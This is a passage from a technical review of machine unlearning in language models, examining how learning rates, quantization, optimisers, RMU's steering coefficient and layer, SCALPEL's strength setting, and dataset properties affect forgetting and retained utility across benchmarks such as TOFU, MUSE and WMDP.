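| 10⁻⁴ | essentially unchanged |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | successful forgetting |

Raising the learning rate tenfold, from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, produced almost no forgetting, but then doubling it to 2 × 10⁻⁴ was enough to make the model forget. The sweep covers one method on one group of concepts, with a single random seed, so it can't show how common such sharp thresholds are.

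The rates chosen for the other methods suggest that the problem is wider. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, they ranged from 10⁻⁶ for gradient ascent to 2 × 10⁻⁴ for IDK, a factor of 200. The researchers tried four rates for each of eight methods on each of two models. In 11 of these 16 searches, they selected the highest of the four, so an even higher rate might have worked better.

The learning rate can change which unlearning method looks better. KL Min combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retain text. On LLaVA, it appeared completely ineffective at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ but overtook RMU at 5 × 10⁻⁵, where it reduced performance on forget questions with images by 45%. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the learning-rate search stopped at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the reduction was only 2.4%. KL Min may work badly on Qwen, but the learning rate may also have been too low.

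### Small changes and 4-bit quantization

An unlearning run can also pass the usual tests even though it changed the weights too little. Companies often quantize a model, which means rounding its weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. This rounding can erase small changes and bring back the knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed.

In the simplest form of quantization, each weight moves to the nearest multiple of a step size Δ. For a group of weights w stored with N bits,

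Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight in a group is 0.1, the rounding intervals are 0.0125 wide at 4 bits and about 0.0008 wide at 8 bits. Unlearning changes the rounded model only where it pushes a weight across the boundary between two intervals. If a run shifts each weight by 0.001 and the weights start at random positions within their intervals, about 8% of them cross a boundary at 4 bits, and all of them do at 8 bits. If a learning rate ten times higher increased the shift to 0.01, about 80% would cross at 4 bits.

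In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found on MUSE that models unlearned with a retain loss kept an average of 21% of the target knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. They pointed out that unlearning benchmarks used peak learning rates of 10⁻⁵ or lower, and as low as 10⁻⁸ in the search on RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge. Meta had trained Llama 3 8B at 3 × 10⁻⁴.

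The next table gives some of their results on MUSE Books. The first number in each cell measures how closely the model reproduces the forget text, and the second measures its knowledge of the retain set. Both are out of 100.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 / 66.9 | 99.0 / 65.7 | 85.3 / 50.5 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changed retain predictions | 13.0 / 33.7 | 12.4 / 35.1 | 75.6 / 51.3 |
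| Gradient difference | 0.0 / 44.2 | 0.8 / 43.7 | 17.9 / 51.9 |
| NPO with a cross-entropy retain loss | 0.4 / 58.6 | 0.9 / 50.5 | 66.0 / 53.2 |

At 4 bits, the model in the second row resembles the quantized original on both measures. Quantization lowered the original model's retain score but raised the unlearned model's, which supports the explanation that many weights in the two models round to the same values. The model unlearned with gradient difference recovered far less of the forget text than the one unlearned with NPO, although both methods had almost completely suppressed it at full precision.

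GPTQ and AWQ, quantization methods that use sample text to reduce rounding errors, produced similar results on MUSE News. Gradient ascent without a retain loss showed no recovery only because it had destroyed the model.

Zhang and colleagues tried higher learning rates, from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, and limited the damage by updating only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set. For the method in the second row, this lowered the 4-bit forget score from 75.6 to 16.4, but the retain score dropped from 51.3 to 35.5. With gradient difference, the model still scored 49.3 on the retain set at full precision, but its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2. The higher rate apparently fitted the model to the retain data at the expense of other abilities. They describe their remedy as highly sensitive to its hyperparameters, and they had to search values of λ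 from 1 to 400.

Later experiments suggest that quantization does not always undo unlearning. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small matrices for each weight matrix, whose product is added to it. LoRA restricts how training can change the model, which allowed them to use learning rates of 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁴. They merged the changes into the weights before quantization, so rounding could have erased the changes.

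On MUSE Books, LoRA raised the 4-bit retain score of NPO with a cross-entropy retain loss from 50.17 to 58.10. For gradient ascent with the penalty on retain predictions, MUSE's privacy measure moved from −25.68 to −5.86, where 0 means no more leakage than from a retrained model, and both measures of memorisation stayed near 0. But LoRA also requires choosing a rank and a scaling factor, and the search over these, two learning rates and two training lengths covered 48 combinations. Some of the improvement over ordinary training may come from this extra tuning.

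*KUDA* (2026), which introduces a method that alters the model's internal representations, reports no consistent recovery of knowledge after quantization to 8 or 4 bits. On WMDP, the quantized models were about as poor at using hazardous knowledge as the full-precision ones, although 4-bit quantization reduced their utility somewhat. The vulnerability to quantization that Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 therefore depends on how a method changes the weights. Forgetting tests are worth repeating after an unlearned model is quantized, especially if it was unlearned at a low learning rate.

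### The choice of optimiser

The optimiser turns gradients into changes in the weights, so it also affects the final model. *SOUL* (2024) reported that second-order optimisers, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, gave consistently better unlearning across several tasks and models. It also acknowledged that nobody had comprehensively tested the robustness of this result.

In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran NPO on MUSE with four optimisers: the second-order optimiser Sophia, ordinary Adam, and two versions of Adam that compress the gradient to 8 bits or 1 bit. At full precision, all four gave similar forgetting and utility. After 4-bit quantization, the models trained with Sophia and ordinary Adam recovered much more of the content they were meant to forget than those trained with the compressed versions, and the Sophia models recovered the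 most.

They attribute it to noise in less precise updates, which they say leads training towards regions where small changes in the weights have little effect on the loss. They also studied zeroth-order optimisers, which don't calculate gradients. These optimisers shift the weights slightly at random, measure how the loss changes and use that to estimate a direction for the update. This in effect minimises an average of the loss over nearby weights. If forgetting holds across those nearby weights, rounding the weights or training them a little further is less likely to undo it.

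The advantage of 1-bit Adam may have a simpler explanation than the one Lang and colleagues propose. It keeps only the sign of each update, so it moves every weight by the full learning rate, including weights that ordinary Adam would barely change. More weights could then cross a rounding boundary in the same number of steps. Comparing optimisers after they have moved the weights by equal distances would help to separate the two effects.

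Forgetting achieved with zeroth-order optimisers withstood later changes to the weights well but was less precise. Lang and colleagues therefore combine these optimisers with ordinary gradient updates, and report more durable forgetting on MUSE and WMDP without a loss in unlearning quality. Users of this hybrid still have to choose a learning rate and a stopping point, as well as the size of the random shifts.

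## Layer and strength settings in methods that alter internal activations

Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO change the probabilities that the model gives to the forget text. RMU changes activations, the vectors that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer. It trains the model to give forget text activations of a chosen length in a random direction. The effect of the chosen length depends on the activations' original length, which varies with the layer and the model.

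### How RMU works

The method has four steps:

1. Choose one layer of the model.
2. Draw a random vector u of length 1 and keep it for the whole run.
3. Train the model so that its activations on forget text at that layer move towards c · u, where c is the steering coefficient.
4. At the same time, penalise changes in its activations on retain text, using the retain weight λ.

Let h(x) be the edited model's activation on a text x at the chosen layer, and h₀(x) the original model's. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give the loss as

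L(θ) = mean over the forget set of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + λ · mean over the retain set of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. Training starts from the original model, so the retain term and its gradient are both zero at first. The first update therefore comes from the forget term alone, whatever the value of λ.

As *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) explains, the vector u fixes the direction of the shift before training, and c sets its size. Researchers usually draw each entry of u at random between 0 and 1 and then scale the vector. Because all the entries are positive, two independent draws have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 when the vector has thousands of entries, so a new random seed turns the target by only about 41 degrees.

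Published descriptions define h(x) differently. Dang and colleagues define it as the average over all tokens in the text, whereas *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes pushing each token's activation towards the target. The difference matters for c because an average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves. If 100 tokens have activations of length 10 in unrelated directions, their average has a length of about 1. A target of length 6.5 is then much longer than the average but shorter than each individual activation.

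Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split the token-by-token loss into two parts. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations and z̄ is their mean, then

mean of ‖z − c·u‖² = ‖z̄ − c·u‖² + mean of ‖z − z̄‖²

Reducing ‖z̄ − c·u‖² moves the mean activation toward the target, and reducing the rest of the loss, which measures the spread around the mean, pulls the activations together. If the activations have length 10 and point in unrelated directions, their mean is close to zero, so the spread contributes about 100 to the loss and the squared distance from the mean to the target contributes about c². The spread therefore makes up most of the loss at c = 6.5, where the distance term is about 42, but very little of it at c = 300, where the distance term is about 90,000.

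One example, from TOFU, is a fictitious author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. If RMU moves all forget activations to the same point, the later layers receive the same input for both parents. The model then has to give the same occupation for both or fail to answer.

Dang and colleagues explain in a similar way why RMU makes a model forget. They assume that every forget token's activation ends up at c·u plus a small random error, so the next-token logits hardly depend on the preceding text. To test this, they asked Zephyr-7B 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity and recorded the highest logit for each of the 30 tokens it generated in reply. These logits were generally lower after RMU, so the model was less confident in its output. Their analysis also suggests that a larger c makes the logits more random, but they can't fully prove this because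 the layers above the edit are too nonlinear.

### Why c, the layer and λ depend on one another

Suppose an activation has length 10 and is at right angles to u. Its distance from the target is √(10² + c²), which is about 12 for c = 6.5 and about 300 for c = 300. The gradient of a squared distance is twice the distance, so the forget term's gradient is about 25 times larger with the larger c. The retain term does not contain c, so it does not grow to match.

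A simple case shows how much protection this costs. Suppose that a change in the weights shifts a forget activation towards its target by x and also shifts a retain activation by x. If d is the starting distance, the two terms add up to (d − x)² + λx², which is smallest at x = d/(1 + λ). The table gives the result for λ = 1,200, the value that Dang and colleagues used:

| c | Distance to target | Forget push relative to c = 6.5 | Shift in retain activation | λ that would keep the shift at 0.01 |
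|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 12 | 1 | 0.01 | 1,200 |
| 30 | 32 | 2.7 | 0.03 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 100 | 8.4 | 0.08 | 10,100 |
| 300 | 300 | 25 | 0.25 | 30,200 |

In a real model, many weight changes affect the forget and retain texts differently, so RMU can move forget activations a long way while keeping retain activations near their old values. But some changes still affect both texts, and for those, the same retain weight λ protects retain activations far less when the steering coefficient c is larger. AdamW does not correct for this, because a larger c changes the ratio between the forget and retain terms of the loss.

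Dang and colleagues found that larger values of c lowered accuracy on WMDP faster and further, but also caused a significant drop on MMLU.

The choice of layer matters because activations vary in length between layers. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. If every layer added a vector of length 2 in an unrelated direction, the total would have a length of about 5 after 7 layers and 11 after 30. The total grows faster if the outputs point in similar directions or if later layers produce longer outputs. Its length also depends on how many entries an activation has and on the size of the model's weights. Ordinary training does little to standardise this length, because Llama-type models rescale the total before each layer processes it.

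To measure the effect of the layer, Dang and colleagues kept c at 6.5 and applied RMU to Zephyr-7B at each layer from 3 to 31. It worked only at layers 3 to 10. In these layers, activations on forget text were shorter than 6.5 and grew towards that length during training. In the later layers, they were longer than 6.5 from the start and their length did not change, so the forget loss did not converge.

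A rough calculation suggests why. The model can reduce the forget loss by adding the same vector c·u to the activation of every forget text. Removing the original activation as well is harder, because that requires a different correction for each text. If the original activation has length L and is at right angles to u, adding c·u reduces the loss from L² + c² to L². The next table shows how far this gets, with a cosine of 1 meaning that the activation points exactly along u:

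| Activation length L | c | Share of forget loss removed | Cosine with u afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | 91% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 30% | 0.54 |
| 50 | 6.5 | 2% | 0.13 |
| 50 | 250 | 96% | 0.98 |

When L is 50 and c is 6.5, the added vector barely changes the activation's direction, and the later layers still receive almost all of the original information. This fits another finding by Dang and colleagues, that activations on forget text aligned more closely with u as c increased.

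They also added a fixed amount of noise to the activations of Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and measured how much it changed the output of the layers above. Deeper layers were less sensitive to the noise, and the sensitivity differed between models. RMU therefore needs a larger c when it is moved to a later layer, such as from layer 7 to layer 20. The larger c then requires a larger λ to protect retain text equally well.

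### Settings chosen for particular models

The early version of the WMDP method, which Li and colleagues call CUT, used a different target from RMU's. They computed the model's activations on the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a hazardous topic, and subtracted the expert activation from the novice one. CUT pushes each forget activation toward its original value plus c times this difference. The initial distance to the target is therefore c times the length of the difference, regardless of the activation's own length, so c = 50 in CUT is not comparable with c = 50 in RMU.

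Li and colleagues used c = 50 for both models. They searched λ values between 1 and 10,000 and chose 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B. They also searched over the layer, starting from the third, and over training lengths from 10 to 1,000 updates. Yi-34B's biology score fell from 76.3% to 30.9% and its MMLU score from 72.9% to 69.0%. Zephyr-7B's biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, so two values of λ that differ by a factor of about 700 led to similar forgetting.

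A difference in activation length can't by itself explain such a large gap. CUT builds its target from the model's own activations, so if all activations were ten times longer, both terms of the loss would grow a hundredfold and λ could stay the same. The chosen layers or training lengths may have differed, or hazardous and ordinary text may share weights to a different degree in the two models. Using one model's λ on the other would have protected the retain text far too much or far too little.

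Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, tuned RMU on Llama-3-8B separately for biology and cybersecurity. They tried c at 5, 10, 30, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 and the learning rate at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and left the layer and all other unlisted settings at their defaults. They then chose the configuration with the largest drop in WMDP accuracy and the smallest drop in MMLU accuracy. This rule does not specify how much MMLU accuracy to give up for a given drop in WMDP accuracy, so two people could apply it to the same runs and choose different configurations.

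The table lists the values chosen in these studies:

| Model and topic | Method | c | Retain weight λ | Learning rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, both topics | CUT | 50 | 5,000 | not listed | Li and colleagues |
| Yi-34B, both topics | CUT | 50 | 7 | not listed | Li and colleagues |
| Zephyr-7B, both topics | RMU, layer 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Dang and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B, biology | RMU | 30 | unclear | 10⁻⁵ | Diamant and colleagues |
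| Llama-3-8B, cybersecurity | RMU | 100 | unclear | 10⁻⁴ | Diamant and colleagues |

Changing only the topic thus more than tripled the chosen c and raised the chosen learning rate tenfold. The chosen configurations also reduced general performance. In biology, accuracy fell from 69.1% to 25.0% on WMDP and from 60.1% to 40.2% on MMLU. In cybersecurity, WMDP accuracy fell from 44.4% to 26.6% and MMLU accuracy fell to 23.0%, below the 25% expected from random guessing.

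For Zephyr-7B, Diamant and colleagues did no search and used a model that RMU's developers had already released. Its MMLU score was 57.6%, only 1.1 points below the original model's, while its biology score had fallen from 65.9% to 31.7%. Judged by the Llama results alone, RMU would seem to ruin a model, but it did little general harm to Zephyr. Llama may be harder to edit, or the search may have missed better settings for it.

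The retain weight may be one cause of the damage to MMLU. Diamant and colleagues report an "intervention strength" α of 5 for both topics without defining it, and Dang and colleagues use α for the retain weight. If α also means the retain weight here, it is 240 times smaller than the 1,200 used by Dang and colleagues. In the simple case above, with activations of length 10, the retain activation would then shift by about 5 for biology and 17 for cybersecurity, compared with 0.01 for c = 6.5 and λ = 1,200. Shifts that large would explain the damage, though the higher learning rate could also have contributed in cybersecurity.

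The biology model resisted attempts to extract the removed knowledge better than models edited with the four other methods tested, but a model this badly damaged may have less knowledge left to extract.

### Adaptive RMU

Dang and colleagues concluded that RMU works when c is larger than the length of the activations on forget text. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, therefore sets the length of the target separately for each forget text. It replaces c with β · ‖h₀(x)‖, which is a fixed multiple β of the activation's length in the original model. The forget loss becomes

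F(θ) = mean over the forget set of ‖h(x) − β · ‖h₀(x)‖ · u‖²

and the retain term stays the same. With β = 5, an activation of length 2 gets a target of length 10, and an activation of length 50 gets one of length 250. In both cases, adding the target vector to the activation gives a cosine of 0.98 with u, so the edit turns the activation equally far at early and late layers.

Scaling the target also makes λ easier to reuse across layers. For an activation perpendicular to u, the starting distance is √(1 + β²) times the activation's length, or about 5.1 times for β = 5. If retain activations are about as long as forget activations, then at λ = 1,200 the shared shift calculated earlier is about 0.4% of their length at any layer. With a fixed c, this percentage changes from layer to layer.

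On Zephyr-7B, Adaptive RMU improved on RMU at most layers. Averaged over layers 11 to 31, where RMU had failed, it lowered accuracy by a further 15.6% on biology and 9.6% on cybersecurity. Averaged over layers 3 to 10, where RMU already worked, the further reductions were 13.1% and 3.6%. Adaptive RMU's advantage therefore can't come only from fixing layers where c was too small.

The scores at layer 7 suggest another reason:

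| Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7% | 43.5% | 58.1% |
| RMU, c = 6.5 | 28.8% | 28.8% | 56.8% |
| Adaptive RMU, β = 5 | 23.7% | 26.5% | 55.0% |

Adaptive RMU forgot more than ordinary RMU but also lost 1.8 more points on MMLU. Raising c in ordinary RMU has the same two effects, so both results may lie on roughly the same trade-off curve. Dang and colleagues searched four values of β (2, 3, 5 and 10) for their adaptive method but took c = 6.5 from earlier work. A search over c at layer 7 would show whether scaling the target improves the trade-off there or only acts like a larger c. The case for the adaptive version is clearer at later layers, where a c chosen for layer 7 has almost no effect.

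Dang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing β by grid search only partly solves the problem. They claim that the search becomes smaller, because the same β can work for many layers, while a c that suits one layer may fail at the next. Testing four values of c at each of the 29 layers they covered would take 116 runs, compared with four runs for β at a layer chosen in advance. The user still has to choose that layer, as well as λ, the learning rate and the number of steps. They kept λ at 1,200 and trained for 500 steps, so their results do not show how much the adaptive version depends on either setting.

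### A strength that users can change after training

Trying another value of c or β requires running the training again. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) avoids this with SCALPEL, a method that leaves the language model's weights unchanged and subtracts part of the activation each time the model runs. The user can change the amount subtracted at any time.

The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network trained to describe each activation as a sum of a few features. A feature q has a fixed direction d_q and an activity z_q(h) that depends on the activation h. Users select the features that respond to the forget set, and the method then computes

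new h = h − α · sum over the selected features of z_q(h) · d_q

Here α is the strength of the edit, not a retain weight. (The full formula also converts between the autoencoder's scale and the model's.) Setting α to 0 leaves the model unchanged, 1 subtracts the features' estimated contribution, and larger values subtract more than that. The edit has no effect on text that activates none of the selected features.

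Ordinary sparse autoencoders are poor at isolating a narrow target, such as one fictitious author out of 200. Their training rewards accurate reconstruction of the whole activation, which favors features that capture large variations. In a Qwen model, Zehavi and colleagues removed the three main directions of variation in ordinary text from the forget activations and found that the three largest remaining directions had about 329 times less variance. Giving a single author a separate feature therefore does little to improve reconstruction.

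SCALPEL adds a second training goal to correct this. For each author to be forgotten, the researchers generate many rewordings of the facts about that author, partly by translating them into French, Spanish or German and back. They train the features to respond alike to all versions of one author's facts and differently to retain text and Wikipedia. They score each feature by dividing its average activity on the author by its average activity on this background text. The five best features per author scored 1.9 on average in an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 24.5 in SCALPEL.

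The score also limits the side effects. If every selected feature scores at least s, and A is the sum of their average activities on the target, then the average shift in background activations is at most

α · A / s

With A = 5 and s = 10, the limit is 1 for α = 2 and 2 for α = 4. A user who doubles α can keep the same limit by also doubling the score threshold, if enough features reach it. So the two have to be tuned together, much like c and λ in RMU. The limit applies to the average size of the shift and does not guarantee that the model's answers stay the same.

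Zehavi and colleagues tested SCALPEL on the 10% version of TOFU with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They gave every method 25 tuning trials per model and reran the chosen configuration with five random seeds. Then they varied α and plotted utility against the probability the model assigned to the correct forget-set answers. With an ordinary sparse autoencoder, utility dropped substantially as this probability fell. SCALPEL kept more utility at the same level of forgetting, and its curve lay on or near the best trade-off over the range that matters in practice.

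The SCALPEL paper describes its method as competitive with gradient difference and RMU, not as better. Even that result depends on the choice of layer, because the paper applies all the activation-based methods at the fourth layer before the output and does not claim that this layer is the best. Dang and colleagues found that RMU with a fixed c = 6.5 failed at late layers. In the SCALPEL comparison, tuning could have compensated by changing the activations more strongly, but RMU might have had a better trade-off between forgetting and retaining at an earlier layer.

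Changing α requires only a new evaluation, so one trained autoencoder yields a whole trade-off curve. Training the autoencoder still requires choosing the layer and the weights on its several loss terms, and each choice can shift the curve. SCALPEL filters the knowledge out while the language model runs but leaves it in the model's weights, so anyone who has those weights can bring it back by running the model without the filter.

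## Why settings found on one dataset fail on another

A new dataset can make the trade-off curve worse, which retuning can't fix, or it can change only which point on the curve a given learning rate and retain weight λ produce. Diamant and colleagues found different RMU settings for biology and cybersecurity when they searched on the same model, and either problem could be the reason.

### Knowledge from fine-tuning and from pre-training

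TOFU fine-tunes a model on fictitious authors shortly before the model has to forget them. The hazardous knowledge in WMDP comes from pre-training, the long first phase of training on general text. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* reviews eight earlier benchmarks for image-and-text models, six of which test the removal of fine-tuned knowledge.

The paper compares pre-trained and fine-tuned knowledge by pairing real faces with synthetic identities and real landmarks with fictitious ones. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on 40 synthetic people and 40 fictitious landmarks, then ran NPO with identical settings on the real and invented concepts. Performance on the fine-tuned concepts collapsed within the first pass through the data, while performance on the pre-trained ones declined much more slowly in both models. Averaged over eight methods, the gap was in the same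 direction but smaller, because some methods caused very little forgetting and others ruined the model.

A training length that works for forgetting invented people may therefore be too short for real ones. But the researchers used LoRA for both fine-tuning and unlearning, and they warn that training all the weights may give different results. A small LoRA update may undo another more easily than it can remove knowledge spread throughout the model.

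The paper also gives a theoretical argument in Proposition 1. Let θ₀ be the pre-trained model. The target score measures the model's knowledge of the concepts to forget, and the retained score measures its knowledge of the concepts to keep. Forgetting succeeds when the target score falls to a threshold τ.

If fine-tuning added the target knowledge, the model before fine-tuning, θ₀, already scores below τ. With no further assumptions, subtracting the fine-tuning update restores θ₀ and returns the retained score to exactly what it was before fine-tuning.

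If the target knowledge comes from pre-training, θ₀ scores above τ by some amount γ, and forgetting requires moving the weights by at least γ/K. Putting this distance into the earlier lower bound on lost knowledge gives the minimum loss in retained score for any nearby model that forgets successfully:

μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K

As before, the result assumes that K limits how fast the target score can change, that ε₀ limits how fast the retained score can improve, and that every move of length d carries a penalty of at least (μ/2) · d².

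The proof also requires ε₀ to be smaller than μγ/(2K), which makes the bound positive. With invented values of K = 1, μ = 2 and ε₀ = 0.1, lowering the target score by 0.5 reduces the retained score by at least 0.20, and lowering the target score by 1 reduces the retained score by at least 0.90.

The researchers call the penalty a strong assumption, and it has to apply to every possible change in the weights. In a network with billions of weights, some changes may well affect the target and almost nothing else, and then the assumption fails.

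The argument about fine-tuned knowledge is also limited, because restoring θ₀ removes everything the model learned in fine-tuning, which on TOFU includes what it should remember about other authors. Restoring θ₀ therefore avoids losing knowledge the model should keep only when all of that knowledge predates fine-tuning. For a benchmark like TOFU, the measured speed of forgetting is better evidence than the proposition.

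### Facts that share a passage

How the training text combines facts also matters. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned models on the same facts written in different ways, then tried to remove some of them. Their two datasets were Eval-DU+, which contains 862 facts about the families and lives of 100 fictitious people, and TOFU+, an extension of TOFU.

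They used gradient ascent and task vectors. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the forget set, then subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original model. They varied the number of gradient-ascent steps or the multiple to trace a trade-off curve for each case. They then divided the forget and retain scores by their starting values and measured the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means the model loses both kinds of knowledge at the same rate, and an area of 1 would mean it loses only the target knowledge.

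When each training text contained a single fact, the area was generally around 0.6 or higher. It fell to nearly 0.5 when passages mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, except for gradient ascent with Llama-2-7B on TOFU+. One mixed passage, for example, gives a man's birth year, job, wife and sons. The researchers had already varied the strength of unlearning, so an area near 0.5 means that stopping earlier or later would not have helped. They found the same pattern with gradient difference, which includes a retain loss.

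The model may come to attach all the facts in a passage to the person's name, so that changing one disturbs the others. In line with this, unlearning worked better when the forget set consisted of whole passages. It also worked better when each fact had its own sentence.

TOFU's standard forget sets follow the easier pattern, because they contain all 20 questions about each chosen author. In an earlier version of the study (Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025), the researchers picked 100 facts to forget at random from Eval-DU+, so a passage about one person was likely to mix facts to forget with facts to keep. In TOFU+, all 40 facts to forget belonged to two authors. Settings tuned on TOFU therefore have not been tested on the harder task of removing someone's address while keeping their career.

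The number of wordings used for each fact in the training data also changed the trade-off. Unlearning became harder when the model had learned the forget facts in three wordings instead of one, and easier when it had learned the retain facts in three. Using three wordings for everything improved the trade-off overall. In the 2025 version, the extra wordings raised Llama-2-7B's average probability of completing unseen descriptions of Eval-DU+ facts from 0.47 to 0.68, while its probability on the training texts stayed about the same (0.95 with one wording and 0.92 with three). Models that memorise their training text about equally well can therefore differ in how well they complete new wordings of the same facts.

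Wu and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models. If pre-training works the same way, two models that know the same facts may need different settings, depending on how often each fact appeared in the training text and what appeared beside it. Users usually can't check this, because developers rarely publish the text.

*Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based method* (2024) found that using gradient ascent to remove examples unlike the rest of the training data hardly affected BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference text. Removing typical examples made performance worse, although a reference model that had never seen those examples showed no such drop. The paper suggests that gradient ascent may need a retain loss when the examples being removed are typical. A user who tunes on unusual examples could easily conclude that λ hardly matters.

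### Overlap that separate test questions miss

Most benchmarks test forget and retain material in separate questions, which can make a configuration look better balanced than it is. In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) wrote combined questions for four benchmarks, including TOFU, WMDP and RWKU. One combines a question about what Harry Potter sees in a magic mirror with one about the fantasy trilogy *His Dark Materials*. Unlearned models gave significantly less information about the retain part than when given that part alone.

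Another test puts terms from the forget set in the wrong answer options of ordinary MMLU questions. For example, one wrong option in an algebra question is "Mpro", the name of a viral enzyme. The correct answer stays the same, but some unlearning methods made models so sensitive to these terms that they answered incorrectly or at random.

Existing methods did significantly worse on BLUR than on the original benchmarks, and gradient ascent often matched or beat newer methods. A search that tests forget and retain questions only separately can therefore favour settings that make a model react too strongly to words from the forget set, because that reaction does not lower the score.

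Sometimes it is unclear which answer to reward. Hu and colleagues give the example of asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botulinum toxin is both a medicine and a possible biological weapon, so the question could belong in either the forget set or the retain set. Such questions have no correct trade-off curve until someone decides where they belong.

### The size and format of the forget set

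Zhang and colleagues needed a larger λ when a model had to forget more of the fictional authors in TOFU. Settings can also fail when the forget set shrinks. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) tuned several methods on the 10% version of TOFU and reused the settings on the 5% and 1% versions.

The researchers had a language model grade the answers. The net score is the percentage loss on forget questions minus the percentage loss on retain questions, so a perfect score is 100. A fact counted as forgotten only if it stayed hidden under several rewordings of the question. The table gives the net scores for three methods on Llama-3.2-1B. SatImp extends weighted gradient ascent with an estimate of each token's importance, and ATWU, the researchers' own method, learns which tokens to target during unlearning.

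| Method | 10% version, used for tuning | 5% version | 1% version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 41.5 | 35.1 | 0.0 |
| SatImp | 60.7 | 36.3 | 31.1 |
| ATWU | 78.1 | 45.0 | 29.5 |

Shorter training on the smaller forget sets probably explains part of the decline. Every run made ten passes through the forget set with 32 examples per step, which gives about 125 steps for the 10% version, 63 for the 5% version and 13 for the 1% version. At the same learning rate, the model's weights can move only about a tenth as far on the smallest set as on the largest. Yüce and colleagues add that a very small forget set gives ATWU too few examples to learn its token weights. Training for the same number of steps on each set would show how much of the decline comes from training length.

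JensUn failed in the opposite direction. With the reused settings on the 5% version, the 1B model forgot the whole target but lost 97.3% of its retain score. JensUn builds its loss from the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that has an upper limit. According to *Unlearning That Lasts*, this keeps the forget and retain gradients balanced and avoids a catastrophic loss of utility. The result comes from a single run, so it may be unusually bad, but it shows that a bounded loss doesn't guarantee that settings will transfer.

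The format of the forget text matters because only some tokens, often names and dates, contain knowledge to remove. Punctuation and words such as "the" occur everywhere, so making them less likely damages the model's language in general. On the 10% version, weighted gradient ascent scored 41.5 when applied to all tokens, while a similar loss scored 86.2 when applied only to tokens independently labeled as part of the target.

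Short answers and long passages are likely to contain different proportions of such tokens, so the same λ may protect the model's general language well on one forget set and poorly on another. In NPO, the effect of β also depends on answer length.

### The choice of retain data

*Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models* tested unlearning on three forget sets from the pre-training data of Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model: 500 arXiv papers, 2,000 GitHub files and 100 books. The researchers combined gradient ascent on each forget set with ordinary training on either general text or text from the same domain. They report that same-domain text made the method less sensitive to its hyperparameters.

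A plausible reason is that gradient ascent on the code files to be forgotten also lowers the probability of code in general. Ordinary training on other code reverses the general drop. If the learning rate is somewhat too high, both effects grow and partly cancel. General text contains less code, so training on it reverses less of the drop.

Retraining Yi-6B without the forget set would have cost too much, so the researchers estimated a retrained model's next-token accuracy from the original model's accuracy on unseen documents of the same kind. The table compares this estimate with the unlearned models' accuracy. Its last column gives results on HumanEval, a programming test, after the GitHub files were removed.

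| Retain data | Forget accuracy, books | Forget accuracy, GitHub | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.3% | 80.7% | 16.5% |
| Estimate for a retrained model | 50.7% | 72.9% | not available |
| None, gradient ascent only | 52.5% | 78.2% | 14.6% |
| Same domain | 50.1% | 76.9% | 2.4% |
| General text | 52.5% | 78.8% | 14.6% |

Same-domain data brought forget accuracy closest to the estimate in both cases, but it cut the number of HumanEval problems the model solved from 27 to 4, out of 164. Accuracy on the general retain set moved only from 52.7% to 52.5%, so the forget and retain scores alone would not have revealed the damage. Retain data that allows a wider range of hyperparameter settings to work can still leave important abilities unprotected.

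The estimate also shows why a fixed training length transfers badly between domains. The gap between the original model and the estimate was 7.7 percentage points on GitHub files and 4.6 on books, but only 0.04 on arXiv papers. The model predicted these papers hardly better than papers it had never seen, so it had almost nothing to forget. The researchers suggest using the estimate to choose the learning rate and number of steps. Computing it requires only some unseen text of the same kind.

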